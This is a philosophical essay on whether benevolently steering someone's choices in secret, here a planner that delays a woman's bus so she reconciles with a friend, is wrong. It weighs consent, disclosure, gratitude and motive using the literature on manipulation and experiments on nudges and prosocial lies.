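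We can test how much the planner's power matters by imagining someone with much less of it. Suppose the bus driver knows both women and is sorry about their quarrel. One Tuesday he knows the friend is on her way to Mara's stop, so he waits nine minutes at the stop before it. He predicts what will happen, tells nobody, and his plan works. Many people would find this rather sweet. He delayed Mara's bus just as the planner did, but he couldn't do much else to her. So the planner's power is probably a good part of what troubles people.

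Patricia Greenspan offers another explanation of why it might matter who the planner is. She thinks manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, which vary between relationships. A sister who engineered the meeting at the bus stop might only be doing what sisters do. If Mara's employer moved a meeting to make her walk home, she could reasonably say that her exercise was none of its business. But this doesn't explain why the driver's trick seems so mild, since he is little more than an acquaintance, and we usually expect acquaintances to interfere less than sisters.

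### Which right does a late bus infringe?

In 2023 Sophie Gibert argued that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right against interference. She would ask Mara which right the planner infringed. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) sets out Gibert's evidence, which is a set of examples she considers entirely innocent. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will be willing to pay more for a sweater afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he will try something rash. The targets reason worse as a result, but Gibert thinks that nobody has wronged them. By contrast, a negotiator does wrong the other party if he digs up sensitive facts about him to make him too ashamed to bargain well.

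Mara's rights don't seem to explain what is wrong with steering her. If she paid for a bus at ten past eight, perhaps she is entitled to one, but every other passenger has the same complaint, and they would all have it if the driver had overslept. Freedom of movement doesn't explain the wrong either, since Mara could have called a taxi. If the planner had no authority to move the meeting, it may have wronged her employer, who had that authority.

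Privacy is a more promising candidate. To predict that Mara would talk to this friend in the cold, the planner had to know a great deal about her. If it learned this by reading her messages, it infringed her right to privacy before it interfered with the bus. But Mara's sister might know just as much from growing up with her, without infringing her privacy. On Gibert's view, then, the planner may have wronged Mara by how it learned about her, but not by steering her at the bus stop.

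*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that "manipulation" is often the wrong name for the influence of algorithms that select what people see on social media, because there may be no manipulative intention behind it. The right named in the title sounds closer to what the planner's critics have in mind. But Mara made up with her friend and applied for the job for reasons she would recognise as her own, so it isn't clear that the planner infringed this right either.

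In one of Gibert's examples, Molly wants to date Tom and tells him, truthfully, that her rival Sue has only ever dated tall men. She wants Tom, who isn't tall, to conclude that Sue has no interest in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that without a general theory of such rights, Gibert can produce a new one whenever an example calls for it. It would also be hard to devise a theory that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them. And if Gibert is right, the many people who complain of manipulation are misdescribing what is wrong with it, which needs explaining.

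Parmer also disputes the examples of supposedly innocent manipulation. Rugby referees can penalise a player for faking an injury, and American judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. Where the rules do permit manipulation, Parmer thinks they work like the rules of boxing, which permit one person to knock another out even though it is still wrong to do so in the street. Mara hasn't entered a contest with such rules, so they can't excuse the planner if it manipulates her.

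Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view. His account differs fundamentally from hers because he thinks the wrong lies in how a manipulator uses the target's capacity to decide, so he doesn't need to look for a separate right. But neither Parmer nor Renzo can show that the planner did wrong just by refuting Gibert. They would first have to show that it manipulated Mara, and on Renzo's definition it probably didn't.

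### A kind lie and a late bus

If the planner had lied to Mara for her own good, her complaint would be much easier to state. Stokke imagines a doctor who wants a patient to sleep and exercise more, and tells her that she will almost certainly go blind if she doesn't, knowing that the risk is minuscule. The patient's health improves, but she has reorganised her life because of a falsehood. Sissela Bok writes that people who discover a lie about something important see that it kept them from choosing on the basis of the most adequate information. Mara can't make that complaint about the bus, her friend or the job.

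Some benevolent lies don't steer anyone's choices. In Dworkin's example, someone lies to a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash. Stokke adapts the example so that the police tell the lie. Stokke finds it unclear that they manipulate her, but suggests that they may still reduce her control of her own life by distorting her view of it. Hill defended a similar idea in a 1984 essay on benevolent lies. He thought that a person who wants rational control of her life needs a realistic picture of her situation, even when she has no particular decision to make.

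There are also kind lies that deceive nobody. In another of Stokke's examples, Alan needs permission from his boss, Burt, to take a cigarette break. Burt thinks Alan would be better off not smoking, so he says there is no time, though they both know there is plenty. Alan isn't deceived, but he can object that Burt is using his authority at work to manage Alan's health.

| Kind act | Does it rely on a false belief? | Does it steer a choice? | Does the person know who is doing it, and why? |
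|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's warning about blindness | Yes | Yes | No |
| The police officers' account of the crash | Yes | No | No |
| Burt's refusal of a cigarette break | No | Yes | Yes |
| The late bus | No | Yes | No |

Burt's refusal suggests that people can object to kind steering even when it involves no false belief. But Alan can see what Burt is doing, so he can argue with him, complain to someone else or look for another job. The late bus is the only act in the table that steers someone's choice without deceiving her and without letting her see who is responsible.

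Similarly, suppose a dealer secretly stacks the deck in a card player's favour. The cards are real, she plays them well, and she wins. She has still misunderstood the game, and if she found out, she would probably feel that the win wasn't quite hers. The planner's defender can point out that card games require the dealer to shuffle, whereas no rule requires Mara's day to be left to chance. That makes Mara's complaint weaker than the card player's, but she too might have wanted to act differently if she had known about the planner.

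If Hill is right about what people need in order to run their own lives, how often the planner does this matters a great deal. After one arranged Tuesday, Mara is wrong about why a bus was late, which is a common kind of mistake. If the planner has arranged her days since she was twenty, she is wrong about how she met her friends, how she found her jobs and why things usually work out for her. She could know all the relevant facts about every choice she faced and still misunderstand her own life more than the widow does.

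## Do consent, disclosure or later gratitude make it acceptable?

Mara wouldn't misunderstand her life in this way if she had asked the planner to arrange it. She might still be wrong about why a particular bus was late, but she would know that the planner was arranging such things at her request. People who steer others without asking often rely on justifications weaker than actual consent. They say that the person would have agreed, that they would happily tell everyone what they are doing, or that the person will thank them one day.

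### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. The crew go against what he wants at that moment, but hardly anyone thinks they wrong him, because he gave the order while he could still think clearly.

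The agreed day looks easier to defend, since nobody ties Mara up and she never asks anyone to stop. She has given up only some knowledge, which people often do. A runner may ask her paid coach not to tell her how many laps are left, because she slows down when she knows. He then steers her by hiding the number.

But Ulysses told his crew exactly what to do, whereas Mara only asked for "a day like this". If she was thinking of exercise and a better job, she agreed to the earlier meeting and the notice, but perhaps not to a reunion with her friend. A patient who agrees to a knee operation hasn't agreed to have her nose straightened while she is asleep, even if she would be pleased with the result. If Mara told the planner to do whatever would make her life go better, her words cover everything it did, but she probably didn't picture most of it. A considerate planner would check with her again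 before intervening in an old quarrel.

The crew's orders also ran out once the ship had passed the Sirens, while Mara's request may have no end date. She can tell the planner to stop, but it could predict her unease and give her an especially good week before she says anything. Her silence would then be weak evidence that she still agrees. The arrangement would be safer if it lapsed every few months unless she renewed it, provided the planner didn't try to influence her while she decided.

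Her first yes raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even medical ethicists who reject manipulated consent often disagree about which influences are manipulative. Suppose the planner described its offer honestly and Mara accepted, but it made the offer on a lonely Sunday evening because it predicted that she would accept then and refuse on Monday morning. If the timing means that her yes doesn't count, she hasn't consented to anything the planner later did because of it.

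### Surprise parties and strangers

Friends can't ask a woman whether she would like a surprise party next Friday without spoiling the surprise, so they have to presume that she would. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne concludes from such cases that people shouldn't stage an intervention that has to be covert unless they can presume, with enough confidence, that the person would welcome it in theory. Manne suggests imagining that the woman agrees to the party on behalf of her later self, who can't know about it.

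Friends can have good grounds for judging whether someone would welcome a surprise party. They may remember that she loved the one they gave her five years ago, or that she left someone else's early because she hates people staring at her. A stranger knows only that most people like parties, which is a poor basis for deciding about one person, especially if those who dislike surprises dislike them intensely.

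An experiment suggests that people care whether a helper had such grounds. *Paternalistic Lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies, with 2,260 participants, comparing lies whose benefit the liar has to assume with lies whose benefit is plain. Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), reprints the studies. In one study, 388 people imagined that a friend, a colleague and a doctor had each lied to them. The friend, Jill, is having dinner with you at her favourite restaurant while you are trying to lose weight. You ask what she recommends, and she says the salad is her favourite dish, although her favourite is really the double cheeseburger.

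Some participants read that they had talked to Jill about wanting to lose weight, and others read that the subject had never come up. On a seven-point scale of moral character, liars who knew what the person wanted scored 4.54 on average, and those who had only assumed it scored 3.99. Jill tells the same lie in both versions, so participants were judging her grounds for telling it. Knowing what someone wants seems to make a kind lie more tolerable but not admirable, since even the well-informed liars scored only slightly above the middle of the scale.

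Mara's planner has better grounds than any friend for assuming her consent, since it can predict her answer. But even if she would say yes, predicting that isn't the same as asking her. A man may know that his neighbour would lend him her car, but if he takes it without asking, she can reasonably be annoyed, because the decision was hers. His prediction is evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't give him permission the way her saying yes would.

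Doctors rely on presumed consent when they treat an unconscious patient because they can't ask. The planner could have asked Mara months ago whether she would like someone to arrange a day for her, and asking wouldn't have spoiled anything. So, unlike a doctor or the guests at a party, it can't claim that it had to act without asking.

A surprise party is also revealed at the end. The woman learns who planned it and can be delighted or furious with them, but Mara never finds out that her day was arranged. If the planner told her everything that evening, the day would be much more like a party. It might keep quiet for an innocent reason, such as to avoid making the reunion feel less special. But if it keeps quiet because it predicts that she would mind, it can't also presume her consent.

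### Could the planner announce it?

Others have proposed that steering is acceptable if the person doing it could be open about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens applied this idea to nudges. According to Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, he argued that most nudges are permissible only if people keep control over their behaviour, and he wanted everyone to be able to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". But he also thought that nudges typically work best when people are unaware of how they work. If he was right on both points, making many nudges permissible would also make them less effective.

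In 2011 a House of Lords committee treated covertness as one of the main criteria for judging whether a nudge is defensible. According to *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), the committee thought it would be most ethical to tell people directly about a nudge. But it would accept a nudge that a perceptive person could spot, partly because full openness might make the nudge less effective.

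A perceptive diner can notice that the fruit is at eye level and guess why, but Mara can't tell that her bus was late for her sake, however perceptive she is. The planner therefore fails even the committee's weaker standard. On the day it discloses what it is doing, it meets the stronger standard, but Mara may then take a taxi and miss her friend.

A plan that would fail if announced isn't necessarily wrong, as surprise parties show, and a plan carried out openly can still be terrible, as a robbery is. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the planner could be open about its general practice. Police forces, for example, tell the public that some of their cars are unmarked, but not which ones. Similarly, the planner could tell Mara that it sometimes changes small things in her day for her own good, without saying when. If she knew this and let it continue, her situation would be close to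 the agreed day. But if the planner can continue only while she doesn't know it exists, it is probably doing something she would stop.

What the planner discloses also matters. Bruns and colleagues note that someone can disclose that a nudge exists, its purpose, the psychological mechanism behind it, or who is responsible for it. Mara might not mind hearing that someone had delayed her bus so that she could see her friend, but she might be much more bothered to learn that the planner had counted on her being cold and bored.

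### What happens when people know

Researchers have tested Bovens's claim that nudges work best in the dark mainly with defaults, options that take effect unless a person chooses otherwise. Loewenstein and colleagues used hypothetical advance directives, forms stating what medical treatment people want if they become too ill to decide. The participants were Carnegie Mellon graduates and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives two figures for the number of participants, 758 and 1,027.

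Participants received a form with answers already ticked, either for treatments that would prolong their lives or for care that would keep them comfortable. The researchers chose the version at random. They told some participants about the ticked answers before those participants completed the form, and the rest afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

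| What participants knew | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The defaults still had an effect after the warning, though the gap was more than two-fifths smaller. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults may not depend on deception. Their evidence is somewhat thin, because among warned participants the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. The forms were also hypothetical, and the participants were unusually well educated. When they stated their overall goal for care, more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever box the researchers had ticked. It seems that people with firm views ignored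 the default, while less certain people followed it.

The researchers also told participants that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to take the ticks on their first form as expert advice. Yet the last row of the table shows that when participants filled in a fresh form, their answers still leaned towards the old default. Loewenstein and colleagues aren't sure why. Some participants may have wanted to be consistent or not bothered to think again. The default may also have changed how they thought about the question. If so, asking them whether they were happy with their answers wouldn't show that the default had suited them.

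Later experiments mostly show that influence still works when it is disclosed. In 2025 Bruns and colleagues combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, has a more cautious conclusion in its subtitle, that transparency doesn't make nudges less effective.

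The cautious claim is easier to defend. Two of the team's corrections for publication bias reduced the benefit of disclosure to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The benefit also disappeared when the team looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. Some disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, which gave them an extra reason to comply. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 comparisons, and only two studies took place in the field, so we know very little about other kinds of nudge or about choices with serious consequences. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the same kind of experiment, also finds that disclosure generally leaves nudges as effective as before, but warns that conceptual and methodological problems limit what anyone can conclude.

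How much people are told about a nudge may matter too. In 87 tests summarised on a University of Pennsylvania website about norms and behaviour, transparency made nudges more effective in 38% and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of transparency that seemed to make it more effective.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, again found that disclosing a default did not weaken its effect on average. In the working-paper version, which had 623 participants, they report that people who decided slowly responded differently from those who decided quickly. The slow deciders kept the default more often when they knew about it, but those prone to reactance, the urge to resist threats to one's freedom, were more likely to reject it.

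A planner that knew which kind of person Mara was could tell her about a default if the news would make her more likely to keep it, and say nothing if she would rebel. Disclosure would then be another way of steering her. If it told her, she would still be better placed than on the original day, because she could argue with the planner or ask someone else for advice.

These experiments weaken a common excuse for secrecy. If a default works about as well when people know about it, an employer can't easily claim that hiding it was necessary for the good of the staff. But an employer can also openly enrol people in a terrible pension, and many of them will stay in it. So the fact that an influence still works after disclosure doesn't show that it was acceptable, just as Mara's taking a taxi wouldn't show that the late-bus scheme was wrong. Defaults also differ from that scheme, because a person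 can knowingly accept a default if she doesn't care much or would rather not decide, while the scheme works only if Mara turns up at the stop.

Surveys measure whether people approve of nudges in general. According to Bruns and colleagues, solid majorities in Europe and the United States support them, and overt nudges have more support than covert ones. Someone guessing what a stranger would accept can therefore infer that she will probably mind an overt nudge less. But the majority can't consent for her, since she may belong to the minority. Survey respondents have also just been told about the nudges they are judging, unlike Mara, who never hears about the bus.

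### "You'll thank me later"

Parents and matchmakers often predict that the person they are steering will be grateful, and Mara's planner can predict it with certainty. But being grateful for a result is different from approving of the method. A woman may be glad that her brother read her diary, because he learned that she was ill and got help for her. She may also forgive him for reading it, but that implies he had no right to.

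People can also enjoy a result less because of how they got it. Lupoli and his co-authors tested this with a game in which a sender told participants how a coin had landed. Participants believed the sender was a person, but it was a computer program. The message, true or false, determined which prize the participant could win, and the sender gained nothing either way. Participants later learned whether the sender had lied.

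In one version of the game, with 534 participants, a sender's lie could get them two lottery tickets instead of one. Participants rated the moral character of senders who told this lie at 4.70 out of 7, about the same as the 4.50 they gave honest senders. In the other condition, the choice was between a chance of $10 that day and a chance of $30 three months later, which people in an earlier test had found about equally attractive. Liars then scored 3.67 and honest senders 5.40. Participants doubted that these liars meant well, felt that the liars had violated their autonomy, and thought that the liars had misjudged what participants wanted.

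To test whether these participants were simply annoyed at getting the wrong prize, the researchers asked people which prize they would prefer and then ran the game with 223 of them. Satisfaction with the prize averaged 5.49 after an honest message and 4.65 after a lie. The drop was about as large among people who got the prize they preferred. These people were still fairly satisfied after a lie, at 5.30, compared with 4.75 for people who got the prize they liked less after an honest message, though this difference could be due to chance. This fits the modest view that an objectionable method can reduce a benefit's value without cancelling it.

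Explaining the lie helped the liar only a little. In another study, with 528 participants, some senders added that they were just trying to get the participant the prize they thought he would want. This raised participants' opinion of the liars slightly, from 4.31 to 4.74. But when participants could take up to $10 from the sender, they took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders, and the explanation didn't change how much they took.

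Mara's planner didn't lie to her on the original day, so these results bear more directly on the false message. Like the sender who gets people two tickets, the planner knows what is good for her. But participants can see that two tickets are better than one, while Mara would have to take the planner's word that it had understood her life. If she found out, she might well resent it as people resented the liars who guessed. Neither her resentment nor her thanks would settle whether the planner had wronged her, since people can resent a fair exam mark and feel grateful to a swindler.

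### Thanks that the helper produced

On the original day, Mara's gratitude is at least good evidence that she benefited. She had the same values on Tuesday evening as on Monday, and by those values she is glad to have her friend back.

Mara's gratitude is much weaker evidence in the changed-desire variant. She is grateful for the reunion because the planner's songs and photographs made her long for her friend. If the planner had instead shown her pictures of quiet mountain huts until she longed to be alone, and then kept the friend away, she would have thanked it for that too. Her gratitude can't show that the planner chose well if she would have been grateful whichever plan it chose.

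Manne's example of an unwanted love affair raises the same problem. The person may not regret the affair, but only because love has changed her priorities, and she wasn't open to having them change.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines two clear-headed people with different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes, and both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not put them through it. Their contentment afterwards would not be a gain, since both were already content before.

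The same problem affects a well-known standard for nudges. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant this to stop planners from imposing their own ideas of a good life, but people can judge at different times. An employee who joins a pension scheme by default may be glad at sixty that she has savings. If the default had been to stay out, she might have spent the money on travel and been just as glad of her memories. She would judge herself better off under either default.

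In a 2018 comment on the standard, Sunstein accepted that it gives no single answer when people would be content with the results of several nudges, or when a nudge shapes what they later want. He thinks the standard works well when people already have a clear preference or want help with self-control. If Mara has been meaning to ring her friend for months, we can defend the planner's nudge by appealing to her own earlier judgement, without relying on her later gratitude.

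One way to avoid the circle is to go by what the person wanted before anyone influenced her. By that standard the songs and photographs were wrong, which is the right result if Mara had good reasons for ending the friendship. But the standard can't be right for everyone. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love music only because of the lessons, and it seems absurd to disregard that love. A defender can answer that children don't yet have settled values to override. That is true of the girl, but adults also discover new interests through other people, sometimes ones they had no opinion about beforehand.

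Another reply is to ask whether the person would still be grateful if they knew the truth. If we told Mara about the songs, she might laugh, or she might start to wonder whether she really misses her friend. This check exposes gratitude that depends on ignorance. It is less useful against a very thorough planner, which could also have made Mara into someone who doesn't mind being influenced this way. The participants kept leaning towards an old default after hearing about it, which shows on a small scale that knowing about an influence doesn't always undo it.

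Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people actively choose. If most people who think carefully about an old quarrel decide to end it, the planner has some supporting evidence that its own influence on Mara didn't produce. But Mill objected that outsiders' presumptions about people in general may not fit the individual. Mara's friend, for example, may have treated her much worse than most people's friends do.

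It may help more to ask how Mara's desire changed. Suppose the friend had written to apologise and explain what had happened. The letter might have made Mara miss her, and Mara could have checked whether the explanation was true. Her later gratitude would still come from a desire that somebody else had caused, as it does with the songs, but she would have had a reason for the desire and a chance to reject it. The songs may also remind her of something true, such as how much fun she and her friend used to have. But if the planner kept playing them until she gave in, her gratitude is mainly evidence that the method worked.

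## Does a kind motive make the act good, and when does the benefit outweigh the wrong?

Even if neither Mara's consent nor her later thanks can justify the planner, its defender may say it meant well. On the original day it earns no fee, expects no gratitude and cares only how her life goes. We judge helpers partly by their motives, and most people would forgive a friend for a trick they would resent from a salesman.

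### Acting for the right reasons

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because a reputation for cheating would lose him business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it, or, in philosophers' terms, his act lacks moral worth. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have each argued, roughly, that an act has moral worth when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. Charging a fair price is right because customers have a claim to honest treatment, but that isn't why the shopkeeper does it.

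Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over, but he can't bring himself to do it because he has come to see Jim as a person. In Arpaly's view, Huck deserves credit even though he is convinced he is doing wrong. By the same theory, a helper doesn't deserve credit just because he is convinced he is doing good. Whether he deserves it depends on what motivates him and whether the act is right.

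The planner delayed the bus because Mara would be happier with her friend back. If the delay was right, her happiness is surely a large part of what made it right, so the planner's act has moral worth. If the planner had cared only about the fee on the profitable day, its act would have lacked moral worth, like the shopkeeper's, however much Mara benefited.

But this argument assumes that the delay was right. If it wasn't, the planner couldn't have acted for the reasons that made it right, because there were none. We might then blame the planner less because it was kind, but its kindness couldn't show that it was entitled to delay the bus.

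Mara's happiness may also be only one of the reasons that matter. The case as described fits two different planners. One thought about asking her, foresaw that she would keep putting off the call, and delayed the bus with some regret. The other never thought of asking, because her opinion of the plan didn't interest it. Both wanted her to be happy and delayed the bus by nine minutes. But if Mara's say over her own friendships counts for anything, the second planner ignored something that a decent friend would have noticed.

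### Steering too much and too little

Someone can act out of love and still have a fault of character, as overprotective parents do. Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, examines the character trait rather than single acts of manipulation. She treats the trait as a vice on Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. She thinks manipulative people go too far in trying to influence what others do. They may influence the wrong people, or do it in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. People at the opposite extreme keep helpful advice to themselves, or let a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him.

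The danger of being too passive gives the planner a reason to help Mara, but not a reason to hide its help. Its defender can point out that it would seem cold if it predicted that nine minutes at a bus stop would end her two-year quarrel with her friend, and did nothing. But the planner could have told Mara that her friend missed her. Similarly, a host can ask a drunk guest for his keys instead of letting down his tyres and blaming a nail.

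According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron's account probably can't define manipulation, because people can influence others too much without manipulating them. A mugger does this, and so does a man who keeps pressing sound arguments on a cousin who has asked him to stop. This objection matters less if we only want to judge character, because the cousin can complain that the man won't let her run her own life, whichever method he uses.

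A single act is weak evidence of a person's character. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne judges Amélie's kindness by the rest of her conduct. Amélie also secretly torments a greengrocer who bullies his assistant. She swaps his slippers for a smaller pair, salts his liquor and tampers with his telephone, and nearly drives him mad. Manne regards this as the dark side of the same nature. Amélie arranges the lives of people she likes and people she dislikes, and they benefit only if she likes them. Someone she had helped would have reason to worry about falling out with her.

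### Joan's presents

Amélie knows that she is scheming, but some manipulators may not. In an example from Manne's chapter, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, yet Joan doesn't seem to consciously intend this. If asked, she would presumably say, sincerely, that she enjoys being generous.

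Joan could be attempting something without knowing it, and her behaviour could reveal it. Suppose she gives a cashmere coat to the nephew who never rings and a book token to the niece who rings every Sunday, then is irritable for days when he sends only a short note. Plain generosity doesn't explain this pattern very well.

Baron argued in 2014 that manipulators may aim only to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about the means, without being aware of that aim. Manne thinks people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

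Some philosophers would deny that Joan manipulates anyone, because they think manipulation requires a more conscious intention than hers. She might not count as manipulative under Noggle's original account either, since she may sincerely think her relatives ought to feel guilty. But someone who doesn't consider her manipulative can still agree that she is wrong about why she gives the presents.

If Joan can be wrong about this, so can other generous people. A helper may like to be needed, or may find other people's quarrels easier to face than her own, which is roughly what the film suggests about Amélie. Manne remarks that people accused of manipulation tend to reply that they aren't manipulative people, and that this is often self-deception. Joan's example shows that a helper can't rule out such mistakes by examining her own feelings and finding only kindness. Because Joan is fictional,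 her example isn't evidence of how common they are.

Joan's relatives might notice what she misses. They can compare their presents, tease her about them or send one back. If Mara's planner had a motive like Joan's, nobody could notice it. We have stipulated that the planner's motive is pure, but a real person who steers others in secret is the only one who can vouch for his motive.

### How much does the wrong weigh?

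If the planner wrongs Mara despite a pure motive, whether her gain can make up for it depends on how serious a wrong manipulation is. Philosophers hold four main positions on this, which they usually test with the case of the interrogator and the captured bomber.

Absolutists forbid manipulation whatever the consequences, as Kant notoriously forbade lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that absolutists must define manipulation carefully. If the term covered every influence other than persuasion and coercion, they would forbid us to influence anyone except by rational argument or, perhaps, by force. A narrower definition avoids that result, but an interrogator would still have to let people die rather than manipulate someone into giving the information that could save them.

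If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, the lives the interrogator saves can outweigh the wrong, and so, perhaps, can the bomber's evil purpose.

A third position is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but some circumstances defeat the presumption. Playwrights manipulate an audience's feelings and footballers feint, yet neither has even a slight reason to stop. Baron combines this position with the pro tanto view. She thinks that even where the presumption stands, other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

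We can test Baron's combination by asking what the manipulator owes his target afterwards. Hardly anyone thinks the interrogator owes the bomber an apology. Now suppose that only a frightened witness, who had no part in planting the bomb, knows where it is. The interrogator gets her to talk by playing on her guilt about her dead brother. He saves just as many people and seems justified, but he also seems to owe her an apology. The lives saved seem to outweigh a real wrong to the witness, whereas the bomber, by planting the bomb, seems to have forfeited any complaint about being manipulated. The bomber can still complain about other wrongs, such as torture.

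The friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abusive partner is more like the interrogator with the witness. Most people would approve, but he might feel he should confess once she was safe. One could argue instead that her decision to leave defeats the presumption, because he is only holding her to it. The difference affects what he should do next. If he is wronging her for a good enough reason, he has to keep looking for an honest method and stop pretending as soon as the danger passes.

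### Oil for social friction

Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation. He thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, and that it seems so because extreme examples, such as Iago, come to mind first. According to the publisher's description of his 2025 book, manipulation is often bad but also serves as a "lubricant" for social frictions. In a chapter of that book, *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025), he also rejects the claim that manipulators, by exercising power over someone, necessarily show disrespect.

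Cohen argues against the pro tanto view that manipulation is always wrong in some respect by claiming that no one fault appears in every case. This isn't enough to refute the view. Every case could still have some fault, even if they don't all share one, so Cohen needs cases with no fault of any kind.

Cohen has some good candidates for harmless manipulation. A host might laugh loudly at a nervous guest's first joke, which wasn't very funny, so that the guest will relax and talk. Few people would object. But many wouldn't call this manipulation either, and the wider Cohen makes the concept, the less surprising it is that much manipulation is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who uses the word neutrally must still explain what is wrong with the bad cases.

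Mara's late bus fits Cohen's view fairly well. Two women who like each other have let pride and awkwardness keep them apart, and a short delay gets them talking. The planner differs from the host mainly in being further from the people it helps. The host is in the room, where the guest can hear him laugh, and the guest may do the same for someone else tomorrow.

The table compares the four positions, assuming for the sake of argument that the planner does manipulate Mara.

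| Position | Captured bomber | Friend kept from an abusive partner | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Permitted, but an honest method would be better | Permitted, but an honest method would be better | Permitted only if her gain outweighs the wrong |
| Presumed wrong | No objection, if her crime defeats the presumption | Permitted, and perhaps no objection at all | Objectionable unless something defeats the presumption |
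| Not typically bad | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on the details, with no presumption against it |

No lives are at stake in Mara's case, but on the pro tanto view the planner's act might still be justified, since regaining a friend is a large benefit and the wrong seems small. Her case differs from the interrogator's, though, because he weighs a wrong to the bomber against other people's lives, and nobody could expect the bomber to make that decision fairly. Mara bears both the wrong and the benefit, so she could have weighed them herself. Even a dentist who is certain that his patient would accept a minute's pain to save a tooth asks her before he starts drilling.

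In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne discusses "dirty hands", the idea that we should sometimes break a moral rule to save particular people from a bad fate. She doesn't think it fits kind manipulation, where the person helped is also the person wronged. The friend of the woman with the abusive partner can at least say that the woman may have gone back to her partner by tomorrow. Mara's quarrel had lasted two years and could have waited while the planner asked her.

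### Hanna's defence of paternalism

Hanna would think this gives too much importance to asking. In his 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, he argues that we may intervene in a person's affairs whenever doing so serves her best interest and wrongs nobody else. By this principle, the benefit to Mara justifies the planner's intervention, and the planner's motive matters only because kind planners are more likely to do good.

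The principle gives a simple explanation of an example from Mill that few people dispute. A man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, so a passer-by may seize him and pull him back. If this is permissible because the man would otherwise be badly hurt, it seems arbitrary to forbid the passer-by to save a man who knows about the danger from an equally bad fall.

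Hanna may not need the principle to defend the planner against a charge of manipulation. His 2015 definition of manipulation, or at least of certain kinds of it, requires non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", but Mara deliberated perfectly well at the bus stop.

Mill explained the bridge case differently. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so the passer-by is helping him do what he wants. But suppose the man knows the danger and wants to risk it because his dog is stranded on the other side. On Mill's view, the passer-by should warn him and then let him go, even if the passer-by is right that no dog is worth the risk. I think this view gives the best reply to Hanna, which is that being right about what is good for someone doesn't give you the authority to decide it for her. For example, an accountant who is right that his client should sell her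 house still can't sell it without asking her.

Hanna can answer that running one's own life is one of a person's interests, so selling the house behind the client's back would harm the client in one way even if she made a profit. If so, secret steering always harms its target in some way, and the planner has to show that Mara gained enough to make up for it. It probably can, because she kept most of her say at the bus stop. The planner would still have to explain its secrecy, because a hidden method is no better for Mara if telling her would have served her interests equally well.

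### When the benefit is more likely to be enough

Except for absolutists, people who disagree about how much manipulation matters can consider much the same facts when they judge a case. The most obvious is how much is at stake. A friendship may be worth a small wrong, but a walk home in daylight is worth much less, so moving the meeting is harder to justify by its benefit than delaying the bus.

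It also matters whether an open method would have worked. Mara might have ignored advice about her friend, but she would probably have applied for the job if the planner had handed her the notice and explained why it would suit her. She therefore gained almost nothing from the planner hiding its part in her job change.

The relationship between two people affects what they can assume about each other. Greenspan raises the possibility that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the means as well as the end, as a depressed person might when a friend cheers him up. She also considers a weaker condition, that the target would laugh it off. Mara is more likely to laugh it off if the manipulator is her sister than if it is a stranger.

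Power matters too, since people are often more forgiving of manipulation by those who can't safely act in the open, such as women in societies that denied them any other influence. Len Bowers, a nursing professor cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that prisoners' manipulation can be a low-key way of fighting back. Mara's planner doesn't have this excuse, because it could have spoken to her without risking anything.

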